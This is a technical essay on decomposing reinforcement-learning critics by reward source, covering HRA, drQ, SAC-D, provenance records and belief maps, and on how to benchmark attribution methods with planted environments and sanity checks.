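*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRA to speed up learning, not to provide explanations. One source's reward often depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value easier to learn than the total.

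drSARSA's components do describe a real policy, but usually not the one people want explained, because agents normally stop exploring after training. Reducing exploration during training would bring the two policies closer together. The trouble is that an explanation also needs accurate values for actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn them.

For drQ, Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that every component converges to its source value under the optimal policy. The proof covers critics that store a separate number for each state and action, and it assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The usual proof for Q-learning relies on each update shrinking the error on average. A single component's update may not do this early in training, because the best overall action depends on the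 other components and can keep changing. After a finite number of updates, however, each update does shrink the error on average. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough, the best action in each state stays the same, and each component is then estimating its value under a fixed policy. If two actions tie, the choice between them may keep changing indefinitely.

### The CliffWorld test

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural-network versions of all three rules in CliffWorld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. Its four reward types are −10 for cliffs, 10 for gold, a penalty for a monster, and treasure worth 1 in an upper chest or 15 in a lower one. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a chest. The best policy is to go around a range of cliffs to the lower chest while avoiding the monster.

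The paper gives the monster's penalty as −2 in the map caption and −20 in the text. With either penalty, the monster's source value is zero along the best route, because that route never touches it. But the value of stepping into the monster's cell differs by a factor of ten, so anyone repeating the test should compute the exact answers for both.

The discount factor was 0.99. The share of random actions fell from 90% to 10% during training and then stayed there. The learning curves average five runs, with ten test games at each point. The networks trained with the drQ and drSARSA rules learned the best policy, but the one trained with the HRA rule did not.

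Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the accuracy of the learned component values at successive points in training. Each time, they computed the exact component values of the current greedy policy from the known rules of the grid, then averaged the absolute differences between the exact and learned values. The current policy is a good reference because a critic can score well while the agent still plays badly, as long as the critic's values are correct for that policy. The average difference fell to nearly zero for drQ and drSARSA but was large for HRA. The researchers report similar results when the agent's movement included random errors.

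HRA's mistake was clearest in cell (3,4), directly below the treasure. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode, but the HRA agent moved right, hit the wall and stayed in the cell until the episode ended. Its treasure component was reasonable, but its gold component predicted extra gold after any of the three moves that didn't end the episode.

The agent got stuck because HRA overvalued moving into the wall. Moving up is worth 15. If the agent wastes a move on the wall, it can still take the treasure one step later, for 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. To this HRA adds the value of leaving to collect gold, and even one gold bar ten steps away would contribute about 9. The total of about 24 exceeds 15, although the agent can't walk to the gold and take the treasure on the same step. After hitting the wall, the agent is in the same cell with the same estimates, so it makes the same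 choice again.

drSARSA's near-zero deviation is a little surprising. Its values should reflect an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, but the reference assumed one that never does. With four possible moves, the exploring agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off an adjacent cliff, which should lower the cliff component by about 0.25 for each step it spends there. Averaging over the whole grid may have made this difference small next to HRA's error. A designer who wants to test the effect of exploration should compute separate references for the greedy and exploring policies and look at the cells beside the cliffs.

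The test is strong evidence about the update rules but weaker evidence about neural networks. Each reward type had its own linear network, whose input was a list with a 1 for the agent's current cell and a 0 for every other cell. Such a network is practically a lookup table, with little need to generalize from one cell to another.

The paper's second environment, Lunar Lander, had no exact answer to compare with, since the lander's position, speed and angle vary continuously. Juozapaitis and colleagues split its reward into crashing, landing safely, fuel for the main and side engines, and four *shaping rewards*, which are smaller rewards for progress such as slowing down or getting closer to the pad. According to the learned components, the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the decisions of the agents trained with drQ's and drSARSA's rules, even close to landing. This is plausible,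 but the evidence for it is the learned components themselves. Rollouts could have provided an independent estimate.

Some errors are obvious even without a reference. HRA assigned huge positive values to some reward types that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights), which produced small positive values early in training. Bootstrapping then fed these values into later targets and amplified them.

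### Decomposed critics in actor-critic training

The rules above choose the next action from a short list. A robot that can turn its joints by any amount has no such list, so its training usually relies on a separate actor to choose actions. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), on two-legged walking, identifies HRA's use of different policies for different components as a problem. It instead updates every component with the actor's next action, so that all the components describe the same policy.

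MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this idea into a general method. The critic has one output per reward component, each output learns from its own reward, and the actor trains on the weighted sum of the outputs. They applied the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, and called the result SAC-D.

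SAC gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable, and its critic includes future bonuses in its estimates. The contributions of the planted sources therefore don't add up to the critic's output, even if the critic is perfect. SAC-D treats the bonus as an extra component, and a reference decomposition for any SAC critic needs the same component.

SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor tends to exploit a critic's overestimates. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component can produce a total below that of either critic. Suppose one critic estimates 4 for the coin and 8 for the gem, while the other estimates 3 and 10. Their totals are 12 and 13, but the lower estimates for each component add up to 3 + 8 = 11. SAC-D instead takes all its components from the critic with the lower total, in this case 4 and 8.

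Learning the components can change how well the agent performs, as MacGlashan and colleagues found when they compared versions of SAC-D with ordinary SAC on eight simulated control tasks. The version that took the minimum for each component separately did significantly worse than SAC. SAC-D with the correction and a method for balancing conflicting updates from different components did slightly better than SAC overall, though its scores varied more. Without the balancing method, it did badly on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant episodes rarely ended in failure, and the few that did caused large errors in the critic.

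These scores measure how well the agents performed. To check the components themselves, MacGlashan and colleagues compared them with the returns an agent received in Lunar Lander. Most matched well, but the prediction for the landing reward flattened near the end of the episode while the actual return did not. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between. The prediction clearly improved when the critic's input included the time since the lander stopped moving. The component for crashing also sometimes rose above zero, which is impossible for a penalty. Keeping it negative made the values easier to interpret without changing the agent's performance.

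MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the components describe only the policy the agent has learned. In the two-route task, setting the coin's weight to zero would give the right value for an agent that keeps taking the long route, but wouldn't show that a retrained agent would switch to the short one.

Decomposed critics are still used, mostly to improve training. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains a separate output for each reward component. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses one output for the task and another for grasping. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), the components are the goals in a sequence, and the critic adds up the value of reaching each one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) focuses more on explanation.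 It learns what outcome, either a reward or an event, to expect at each future step under a fixed policy.

The name HRA can be misleading in this newer work. The robot manipulation paper uses it for a critic with several outputs, but that structure doesn't determine which next action the update rule uses for each output. A designer using such a critic has to check the rule, because maximizing separately for each source would bring back the phantom gold of cell (3,4).

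There doesn't seem to be a test from 2025 or 2026 that compares learned components with exact ones, so the clearest published comparison is CliffWorld, where the learned components are practically lookup tables. Repeating it with a deep network whose components share layers would take fairly little work, since the exact values depend only on the grid and the policy.

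## Checking what the critic learned

The reference decomposition describes an environment and a policy. A critic trained in that environment may still be far from the correct values, or may have learned some of them from out-of-date experience. An accurate account of its output would then differ from the source values, and scoring would wrongly count it as a mistake. The designer therefore has to decide which of these questions the attribution should answer:

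- How much discounted reward does each source contribute in the environment?
- Which parts of its input does the critic's output depend on?
- Which rewards did the critic's current values come from during training?

The answers are the source values, the critic's *dependence* on its input, and its *provenance*.

A half-trained critic in the two-route task shows how much these can differ. Suppose the critic is a table with one number per position, all starting at zero, and the agent keeps walking the long route. On each pass the algorithm updates S, then A, then B, with a learning rate of 0.5, so each estimate moves halfway to its target.

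On the first pass, S's estimate stays at 0 because A's estimate is still 0. A's estimate then rises to 2, halfway to 4, and B's rises to 5, halfway to 10. On the second pass, S's estimate rises to 0.9, halfway to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. All of that 0.9 comes from the coin, because the gem's reward has only reached B when the algorithm updates S.

| Measured at S after two passes | Coin | Gem |
|---|---|---|
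| Discounted reward from the source on the long route | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Fall in the critic's output if the designer erases the object from the map | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the critic's estimate that came from the source's rewards | 0.9 | 0 |

The middle row is zero because the table's only input is the agent's position. A method that attributes the whole 0.9 to the coin is right about the critic's history, but if we scored it against the source values, it would seem to have missed the source that supplies 69% of the final value.

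The easiest check is to compare the critic's output with the exact total in every test state. If the critic outputs 0.9 where the total is 11.7, the designer should train it longer or score the attribution against its provenance.

More training makes provenance and source values converge, but dependence may still differ from them. If every training map contains both the coin and the gem, a critic that receives a picture of the map can output the correct 11.7 at S in many ways, including by responding to the coin alone. Erasing the coin might then remove the whole 11.7, and erasing the gem might change nothing.

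Even for a perfect critic, dependence and source value can differ. Suppose the critic has trained on many maps, with and without coins, under a policy that always takes the better route. The coin's source value is 3.6, but erasing the coin from the picture lowers the critic's estimate for S by only 2.7, from 11.7 to 9.0, because the agent takes the short route on a map with no coin. The Q-value of taking the long route would fall by 3.6, since that action commits the agent to the route. Q-values are therefore easier to test than state values, although the same problem arises if the agent has more choices later.

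### Keeping a provenance record

To keep a provenance record, the designer adds one extra table per source and repeats every update in it, using only that source's logged reward:

$$V_c(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V_c(s) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma V_c(s')\right)$$

Here V_c is the record for source c, r_c is the source's reward on that step, and s′ is the next state. In the two-route task, the records at S develop like this:

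| Pass | Critic's estimate at S | From the coin | From the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 1.80 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 5.01 | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 6.98 | 2.93 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 11.22 | 3.56 | 7.66 |
| Exact values | 11.70 | 3.60 | 8.10 |

The gem overtakes the coin only on the fourth pass.

The records always add up to the critic's estimate, and the proof is short. Suppose they add up before an update. Summing the formula over all sources turns the separate rewards into r and the separate records into V, which gives

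$$(1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma V(s')\right)$$

This is the critic's own update, so if the records add up before it, they still add up afterwards. They add up at the start, when everything is zero, so they add up after every update.

The proof requires every record to use the same steps in the same order, with the same learning rate. For Q-values, every record must also use the same next action, the one with the highest total Q-value. Each record then follows the drQ rule, alongside a critic that trains only on the total reward. If each source chose its own next action, as in HRA, the records could add up to more than the critic's estimate.

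The same argument works for a linear critic, which multiplies a list of features φ(s), such as the distance to the nearest coin, by a list of weights w. Its update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left(r + \gamma\, w\cdot\varphi(s') - w\cdot\varphi(s)\right)\varphi(s)$$

This formula only adds rewards and weights or multiplies them by fixed numbers, so the designer can keep a separate list of weights for each source, and the lists will add up to w. However, a linear critic changes its estimates for many states at once. An update at A might also raise the estimate for a similar position from which the agent can't reach any coin. The coin's record would rise there too, which helps the designer trace the error to the coin.

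Some algorithms start with high estimates to encourage exploration. The records then add up to less than the critic's output, and the difference is what remains of the starting values. One more record, which begins at the starting values and receives no reward, tracks this remainder. If every estimate in the two-route task began at 8, the estimate at S after two passes would be 8.12, with 0.90 from the coin and 7.22 from the starting values.

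The record can change even when the critic's estimate doesn't. Suppose the coin is worth 1, so that both routes are worth 9.0, and the critic's estimates are already correct everywhere. The agent has always taken the short route from S, so the whole 9.0 at S came from the gem. If it now takes the long route once, the target is still 9.0, with 0.9 from the coin and 8.1 from the gem, so the estimate doesn't change. But with a learning rate of 0.5, the record moves from 0 for the coin and 9.0 for the gem to 0.45 and 8.55. Comparing totals would not reveal that the critic's provenance lags behind the agent's new route. The change in the record also reflects a bookkeeping convention, because the update left the critic's own numbers unchanged.

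### Why the sum fails for neural networks

Neural networks normally start with random weights, so their outputs aren't zero before training. Copies trained on separate sources would each start from an arbitrary function, so their sum would be wrong from the beginning.

Starting all the outputs at zero doesn't solve the problem. A minimal example is a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is their product. It estimates the value of a single state, where a coin and a gem give their rewards at the same time, for a total of 14. The weights start at u = 1 and v = 0, so the output starts at zero. Each training step adds 0.1 × error × v to u and 0.1 × error × u to v, using the values of u and v from before the step.

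| | Output after one step | Output after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the total, 14 | 1.40 | 7.35 |
| Copy trained on the coin's 4 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Copy trained on the gem's 10 | 1.00 | 3.61 |
| Sum of the two copies | 1.40 | 4.48 |

The outputs add up after one training step but not after two, because the size of a step depends on the current weights, and the network with the largest error grew its weights the most in the first step. With enough training, each copy would reach its own target and the sum would be right again. The mismatch is therefore worst in the middle of training, when provenance also differs most from the source values. In a large network, the mismatch may persist in states that the agent rarely visits.

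The designer can still train one network output per source on the same data, taking the next actions from the original critic. These outputs approximate each source's contribution to the value. Any score based on them should be reported with the difference between their sum and the critic's output. A small difference is reassuring but doesn't prove that the split is right, because errors in two sources can cancel.

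### Belief maps

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, keep a similar record by state instead of by source. They wanted to explain an action by the future the agent had learned to expect from it, and they argue that in general nobody can recover this from a finished critic. Their *belief map*, H(s, a), lists the expected discounted number of visits to every state and action after the agent takes action a in state s. It changes at the same moment as the Q-value:

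$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\right)$$

The term 1_{s,a} is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and a 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The map follows the Q-learning update with a visit in place of a reward.

In the two-route task, the map for S after two passes contains 0.75 visits to S, 0.225 to A and none to B, while the final values should be 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Multiplying the visits after two passes by the reward at each position and adding the results gives 0.225 × 4 + 0 × 10 = 0.9, which matches the critic's estimate.

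Yau and colleagues call a map *consistent* if this multiplication reproduces the Q-value for every state and action. They prove that the map stays consistent after every update if it and the Q-values both start at zero. The proof is by induction, as for the provenance record. Multiplying the map's update by the rewards turns the visit into the reward r and the next state's map into its Q-value, which gives the Q-learning update. They prove this for tables trained with Q-learning, double Q-learning (which keeps two tables to reduce overestimation) and Monte Carlo learning (which uses whole returns instead of bootstrapping). In cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the Q-values they rebuilt from the maps matched the learned ones except for rounding error.

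A belief map doesn't require anyone to label the rewards during training. The designer can assign each position's reward to a source afterwards and regroup the sources later. But the map is much larger than a provenance record. Yau and colleagues divided Cartpole into 162 states with two actions, so a critic stores 324 numbers. A provenance record for three sources would add 972 numbers, while the belief map has 324 × 324, or about 105,000.

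The theorem also assumes that the same action in the same state always gives the same reward. Blackjack breaks this assumption, because the reward for sticking depends on the dealer's cards. Yau and colleagues handled this by adding a state for each outcome, such as "stuck and won". A planted gem that gives a reward one time in ten would also need extra states, but a provenance record wouldn't need them, because it uses the rewards the agent received.

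For deep Q-learning, Yau and colleagues train a second network to produce the map. They note that random starting weights break the first step of the induction, so the guarantee fails. The loss function in their cartpole setup would have broken the guarantee anyway, because it caps each error at 1 when adjusting the weights. A single error of 14 counts as 1, but separate errors of 4 and 10 count as 2 together. In a simulated taxi task, they describe the deep agent's comparisons between actions as noticeably fuzzier than the tabular agent's but similar in content. They don't report a measured gap between the maps and the Q-values, so it's hard to tell how much accuracy the deep version loses.

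In their blackjack experiment, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past games. For a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, they plotted the critic's learned predictions of what would follow drawing a card alongside the results of running the policy forward. The poorly trained agent's critic gave too much weight to going bust, which explained why the agent stopped drawing cards so early. Running the policy forward couldn't show this because it used the real odds rather than the critic's predictions.

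If going bust were a planted penalty, the source value computed from rollouts would be small, and the amount in the belief map would be larger. An attribution method that reported the larger amount would be describing the critic correctly. The published comparison consists of pictures for one hand, so it shows that the rollouts and the belief map can differ, but not how often or by how much.

A belief map and a rollout can disagree for reasons other than bad training data. In cartpole, rerunning the simulation from the same starting point always gives the same path, while the belief map spreads over many states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent sees only rough ranges for the pole's position and speed, and slightly different starts within a range lead to very different futures. The designer should average rollouts over all the starting points that look the same to the critic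 before comparing them with the map.

### Deleting a source and retraining

Deleting a source, retraining the agent and measuring how far the value falls can understate that source's contribution. In the two-route task, the agent switches to the short route once the coin is gone, so the value at S falls by only 2.7, although the coin contributed 3.6.

The error can be much larger. If the designer deletes the gem at the end of the long route and leaves the other gem in place, the agent also switches to the short route. The value again falls by 2.7, although the deleted gem contributed 8.1. This measure therefore assigns 2.7 each to the coin and the deleted gem, for a total of 5.4 out of 11.7.

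If the agent is optimal both before and after a source of positive reward is deleted, the value falls by at most the source value. The retrained agent could keep its old policy, which would lose exactly the source value, and it changes policy only if it can do better. Deletion therefore tends to understate treats that have good substitutes. It can also overstate hazards. The monster in CliffWorld contributes nothing along the best route, but the value would still rise if removing the monster opened a shorter path to the treasure.

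These amounts are useful for predicting what a new agent would do in a changed environment. But to measure the coin's contribution to the original agent's value, the designer should keep the policy fixed, as when adding a source. To measure its contribution to a half-trained table, the designer can repeat the original updates with the coin's rewards set to zero and the next actions unchanged. The difference between the two tables is exactly the coin's provenance record.

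Retraining has caused similar confusion in research on image classifiers, where a common way to score an explanation is to delete the features it highlights, retrain the model and measure the drop in accuracy. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, object that this produces a different model from the one being explained. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a model that uses only one feature. If a retrained model can reach the same accuracy with another feature, an explanation that correctly named the first will score badly. The same could happen to a correct explanation of a critic that predicts the coin's reward from the coin itself, if the retrained critic can do equally well using a patch of floor under every coin.

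### The same dispute over images and tables

Researchers who plant features in images face the same problem as designers of reward environments. They know which features determine the correct answer in the data, but a trained model may use only some of them. Four benchmarks address this differently.

Yang and Kim compare models whose reliance on a feature should differ. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked what each had learned by removing parts of the images. Without the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene classifier's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite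 effect. A good attribution method should therefore give the dog more weight in the object classifier than in the scene classifier.

They also varied how many of the ten scene types contained a dog. When only bamboo forests contained one, removing it cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene contained one, accuracy barely changed (95% with the dog and 93% without), since a dog that appears everywhere doesn't help identify the scene. A gem that ends every route should be similarly uninformative.

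The attribution methods often missed these differences. GradCAM, which highlights image regions using a network's last convolutional layer, and TCAV, which tests for whole concepts, closely followed the dog's declining importance. The other methods' attributions changed much less. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-like patch until it had almost no effect on the classifier's output. Most methods, but not GradCAM or the plain gradient, still gave that area much more weight in over 80% of the images.

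Zhou and colleagues doubt that removing parts of an image reveals what a model uses. A classifier may fail on a dog against plain grey because it has never seen such an image, so the failure doesn't show which features it normally ignores. They instead plant a feature and make it the only one that predicts the label. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or blurring, only to images with one of the labels, and trained 100 models on the resulting datasets. Any model that scores well above 50% on new images must be using the artefact.

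Seventy of the models scored above 95%, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the area where the artefact could appear. That area includes places where the artefact is missing, because its absence also reveals the label. None of the five methods came consistently close. SHAP, which estimates each feature's average effect across combinations of features, did best. It put 69% of its attribution in an area covering 40% of the image, where a random map would have put 40%.

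Zhou and colleagues found an even weaker result for attention, the weights that some language models place on each word. They changed every "a", "an" or "the" in beer reviews to "the" if the review had one randomly assigned label and to "a" if it had the other. The model was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using these words, but they received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the text.

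A designer can adapt this approach to critics by placing the coin on half the maps at random, with nothing else on the map to indicate whether it is there. If the agent always takes the long route, S is worth 11.7 with the coin and 8.1 without it. A critic that ignores the coin will have an average error of at least 1.8. If the critic's average error on new maps is 0.2, its output must depend on the coin.

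Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, go further and set the network's weights by hand. To show why, they trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still 100% accurate when shown only the edge objects, but only 50% accurate when shown only the central ones, so it had ignored half of what they planted. Two training images are an extreme case, but they show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without learning the intended solution.

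Their main hand-built network counts the pixels of each target colour to find the most common one, so every pixel of those colours matters equally. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the output with those that lowered it. With a critic, this error would confuse treats with hazards. Integrated gradients measures the output's sensitivity along a path from a blank *baseline* image to the real one. It passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the baseline was black, although the two colours are almost indistinguishable by eye.

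Zhang and colleagues use their test only to catch bad methods. A method that fails on their simple, hand-built network is hard to trust elsewhere, but one that passes might still fail on a trained network, which the hand-built one doesn't fully resemble.

Critics for the two-route task are easy to write by hand. At S, one critic could output the sum of 3.6 if the map has a coin and 8.1 if it has a gem. Another could output 11.7 if the map has a coin and ignore the gem. Both are correct on the original map, but a method that measures dependence should distinguish them. Neither critic has a training history, so they can't be used to test a method meant to trace provenance.

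The most recent of the four, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separates the features that determine the correct answer from those that influence the model. It uses the latter as its reference, even if the model relies on the wrong features. The reference value for each part of an input is how much the trained model's output falls when that part is removed. For images, the parts are body parts of computer-generated birds, such as the wings, beak and tail. The training set includes birds with missing parts, which answers the objection that altered images are unfamiliar to the model.

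The framework's experiments tested nine methods on black-and-white bird silhouettes, sequences of numbers tracing the birds' outlines, and tables with three features. One measure was the overlap between a method's scores and the reference, where 1 is a perfect match. The best overlap was 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for outlines. On tables, the plain gradient reached 0.98 and every other method stayed below 0.8.

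For tables, the reference is the change in output when one feature drops by a hundredth of its range. A gradient measures almost the same thing, so its score is less impressive than it looks. The other methods mostly estimate the effect of removing a feature altogether, which may partly explain their lower scores.

To adapt the framework to critics, the designer would include some training maps with missing coins or gems, then erase each object and record how the critic's output changes. These changes would be a reference for scoring perturbation and gradient methods, while reward decomposition would be scored against the source values and tracing to training data against the provenance record. A perturbation method that erases whole objects would match the reference by construction, so the reference is mainly useful for scoring methods that measure dependence in some other way.

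## Controls, and pairs of environments a method must tell apart

A method can produce an exactly correct attribution without using the critic. In the two-route task, a method that runs the agent along the long route and discounts the rewards gets 3.6 for the coin and 8.1 for the gem, whatever the critic has learned. These values are correct for the environment, but they provide no information about the critic's dependence or provenance. The designer should therefore decide in advance what information each method may use, and withhold the rest.

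| Access | What the method may use | What would leak the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | the critic's weights, its output for any input, a list of objects | reward sizes; a separate critic output for each source; names such as "bonus coin" |
| Critic and environment | also the agent's moves and the total reward at each step | the separate reward for each source; the reward function's code |
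| Training log as well | also every training step and update, in order | the designer's source values; labelled rewards from the test layouts |

The list of objects should include the decoys, or a method could tell from the list which objects give reward. Access to code matters because a language model like the one in *TalkToAgent*, which splits a reward by reading the reward function, would find the answer without examining the critic. The designer also has to decide whether the training log contains labelled rewards or only totals. With labels, a method can rebuild the provenance record of a tabular or linear critic exactly, so scoring it against that record tests only whether it rebuilt the record correctly.

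Answers can also leak through tuning. Most attribution methods have settings, such as the size of the patch that a perturbation method covers. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings for their Atari agents. They tuned on ten states from the same gameplay stream they later used for evaluation, because reinforcement learning has no separate validation and test sets.

The designer of a planted environment can generate new layouts for the final test. Tuning and test data should be split by whole layouts, since neighbouring states in one episode are nearly identical. Colours and reward sizes should differ between the two sets, or a method could learn during tuning that yellow objects are worth 4. The test layouts also need newly trained critics.

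### Twin environments

Twin environments have different true sources but are the same in everything the method is allowed to see. A small change to the two-route task produces a strict pair. Suppose the coin consists of two sources, copper and silver, which always give reward on the same step. In one environment copper gives 1 and silver gives 3, and in the other these values are swapped. The agent receives 4 in both.

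| Contribution at S | Copper | Silver | Gem | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| World 2 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 11.7 |

The critic learns only from the total reward, so the designer can train it once for both environments and give each environment its own set of correct attributions.

A method that sees only this critic has the same input in both worlds, so it gives copper the same amount, x, in both. Its two errors satisfy

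$$|x - 0.9| + |x - 2.7| \geq 1.8$$

so at least one of them is 0.9 or more. The same argument applies to silver. If the method gets the gem right and passes the sum check, it errs by the same amount on copper and silver, so both errors reach 0.9 in the same world. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the average error over many guesses has the same floor. For any pair of twins, the floor is half the difference between the two correct amounts.

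Access to the environment doesn't lower the minimum average error for this pair, because the environment also returns only a reward of 4. A method needs labelled rewards to do better. The pair is therefore a good check for leaks. If a method without labels consistently averages an error below 0.9 across the two worlds, information about the answer has leaked into it.

In another pair, the critic's values are the same but the environments differ. One world is the original task. In the other, the move from A goes straight to the end and pays 13 for a larger coin, while B becomes a separate starting position, one step from a gem worth 10. After training converges, a tabular critic has values of 11.7 for S, 13 for A and 10 for B in both worlds. But the coin contributes 3.6 to the value at S in the original and all 11.7 in the other world, so a method that uses only the table must misestimate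 the coin's contribution by at least 4.05 in one of them. A method that can run the agent should get both right, since a single run from S reveals the difference.

For copper and silver, the right response is to report that the two together contribute 3.6 and that their split cannot be known from the critic. If neither source can be negative, each contributes between 0 and 3.6. If penalties are possible, there is no such limit, since a gain of 10 and a loss of 6 also make 4. An even split of 1.8 each has the smallest worst-case error, but anyone who relied on it when removing copper would expect to lose 1.8 and actually lose 0.9 or 2.7.

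A method shouldn't be able to pass by always reporting that the split is unknowable. To prevent this, the designer can add a version of each world in which copper sometimes gives its reward alone. The agent then sometimes receives a reward of 1 in the first world and 3 in the second, so the critic can learn different values for those states. A method that still reports an unknown split has missed available evidence.

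### Yau and colleagues' impossibility theorem

Yau and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt attributions made after training. They proved that if an environment has more than one optimal policy, a trained agent's values don't determine which future the agent expects. As a remedy, they proposed belief maps, which record expected visits during training.

The proof uses a small example with no discounting. From the start, the agent can move up or down for no reward. In either position, one action then gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. An optimal agent can get 2 by either route, so the value of the start is 2 whether the agent expects to go up or down. If the upper and lower rewards came from different sources, the upper source would contribute 2 under one optimal policy and nothing under the other, which gives an error floor of 1.

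Yau and colleagues conclude that no explanation produced after training is guaranteed to be correct, in this example or in general. This is right if it means that no method working from values alone can succeed in every environment. But the proof depends on the tie, so it doesn't rule out such methods succeeding in environments without one. The two-route task has no tie, so anyone who has an accurate critic and knows the layout can follow the better action at each step and compute the expected visits. If they also know each source's rewards, they can compute the source values.

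Even in the counterexample, knowing the layout removes much of the ambiguity. After moving up, the agent's best action is the one that gives a reward of 2, so we know what follows each first move. The only unknown is how the agent breaks the tie. Many ties also don't affect source values. In an open grid, going right and then up is often as good as going up and then right, and if the agent collects the same rewards at the same times on both paths, every source value is the same.

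Ties occur in trained agents. In the simulated taxi task, the belief maps for the best and second-best actions showed two distinct but equally good plans. But if a designer adjusts the rewards until one action is clearly best in each state, the theorem's premise no longer holds, so the theorem can't explain a method's failure there.

The theorem is a more serious problem for provenance. In the earlier example with two equally good routes, a single walk changed the provenance record but not the critic's numbers, so even someone who knows the whole environment can't tell from those numbers which record is right.

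The copper and silver case shows that source attribution can be impossible even when there is no tie. The agent's route is certain, and a belief map would list it correctly. But multiplying the 0.9 expected visits to A by a reward of 4 gives only a total of 3.6, not the share that comes from each metal.

### Controls that ignore the critic

Simple rules that never consult the critic's weights show how much of a method's score needs explaining. They receive the critic's output of 11.7 at S and divide it as follows:

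| Rule | Coin | Gem | Error per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.60 | 8.10 | 0 |
| Equal split | 5.85 | 5.85 | 2.25 |
| Nearest visible reward gets everything | 11.70 | 0 | 8.10 |
| Rewards counted in rollouts | 3.34 | 8.36 | 0.26 |

A method that can't beat the equal split hasn't shown that it can tell the sources apart. The nearest-reward rule does badly here but would be perfect on a route with only one source. Comparing a method with this rule on each layout separately rules out that the method is only measuring distances on the screen.

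Counting rewards means running the policy, adding up the rewards each source gives without discounting, and scaling the result to the critic's output. In this task, that again produces the split by face value, which is close to correct only because the route is short, so the test needs some long routes. With discounting, counting rewards becomes the rollout estimate of the source values, and no method could beat it except by chance.

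Half-trained critics help test whether a method does more than count rewards. After two passes in the earlier example, the critic's estimate at S was 0.9, all of it from the coin. Counting rewards would assign about 0.26 to the coin and 0.64 to the gem. A method that correctly assigns the whole 0.9 to the coin must have used information about the critic or its training, because the rollouts are the same as for a fully trained critic.

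### Untrained critics and shuffled rewards

The designer can also run the method on an untrained critic, which has the same architecture but random weights, and so has learned nothing about the sources. Suppose its output at S is 0.2. A method that passes the sum check still has to divide the 0.2, so the designer compares the shares with those for the trained critic. If the coin again gets 31% and the gem 69%, the shares probably came from the screen or the environment rather than the critic.

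The designer trains a critic on shuffled rewards by recording many episodes and randomly reassigning the rewards within each one. On the long route, the three moves then receive the rewards 0, 4 and 10 in random order, averaging 4.67 per move. The critic learns a value of about 12.6 at S, but passing the coin is worth no more than any other move. If the method still singles out the coin, it is responding to the coin's appearance or position rather than to a learned link between the coin and its reward. The designer has to shuffle recorded data because a live agent would change its route in response. Training also requires many different shuffles, because a large network could memorize a single one.

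Both controls adapt tests devised for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that a method identifies as important. The parameter test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the maps before and after. The data test compares a normal network with one trained on randomly shuffled labels. The second network reached over 95% accuracy on its training images by memorizing them, but did no better than guessing on new ones.

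Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided BackProp, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. For the network trained on permuted labels, it still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

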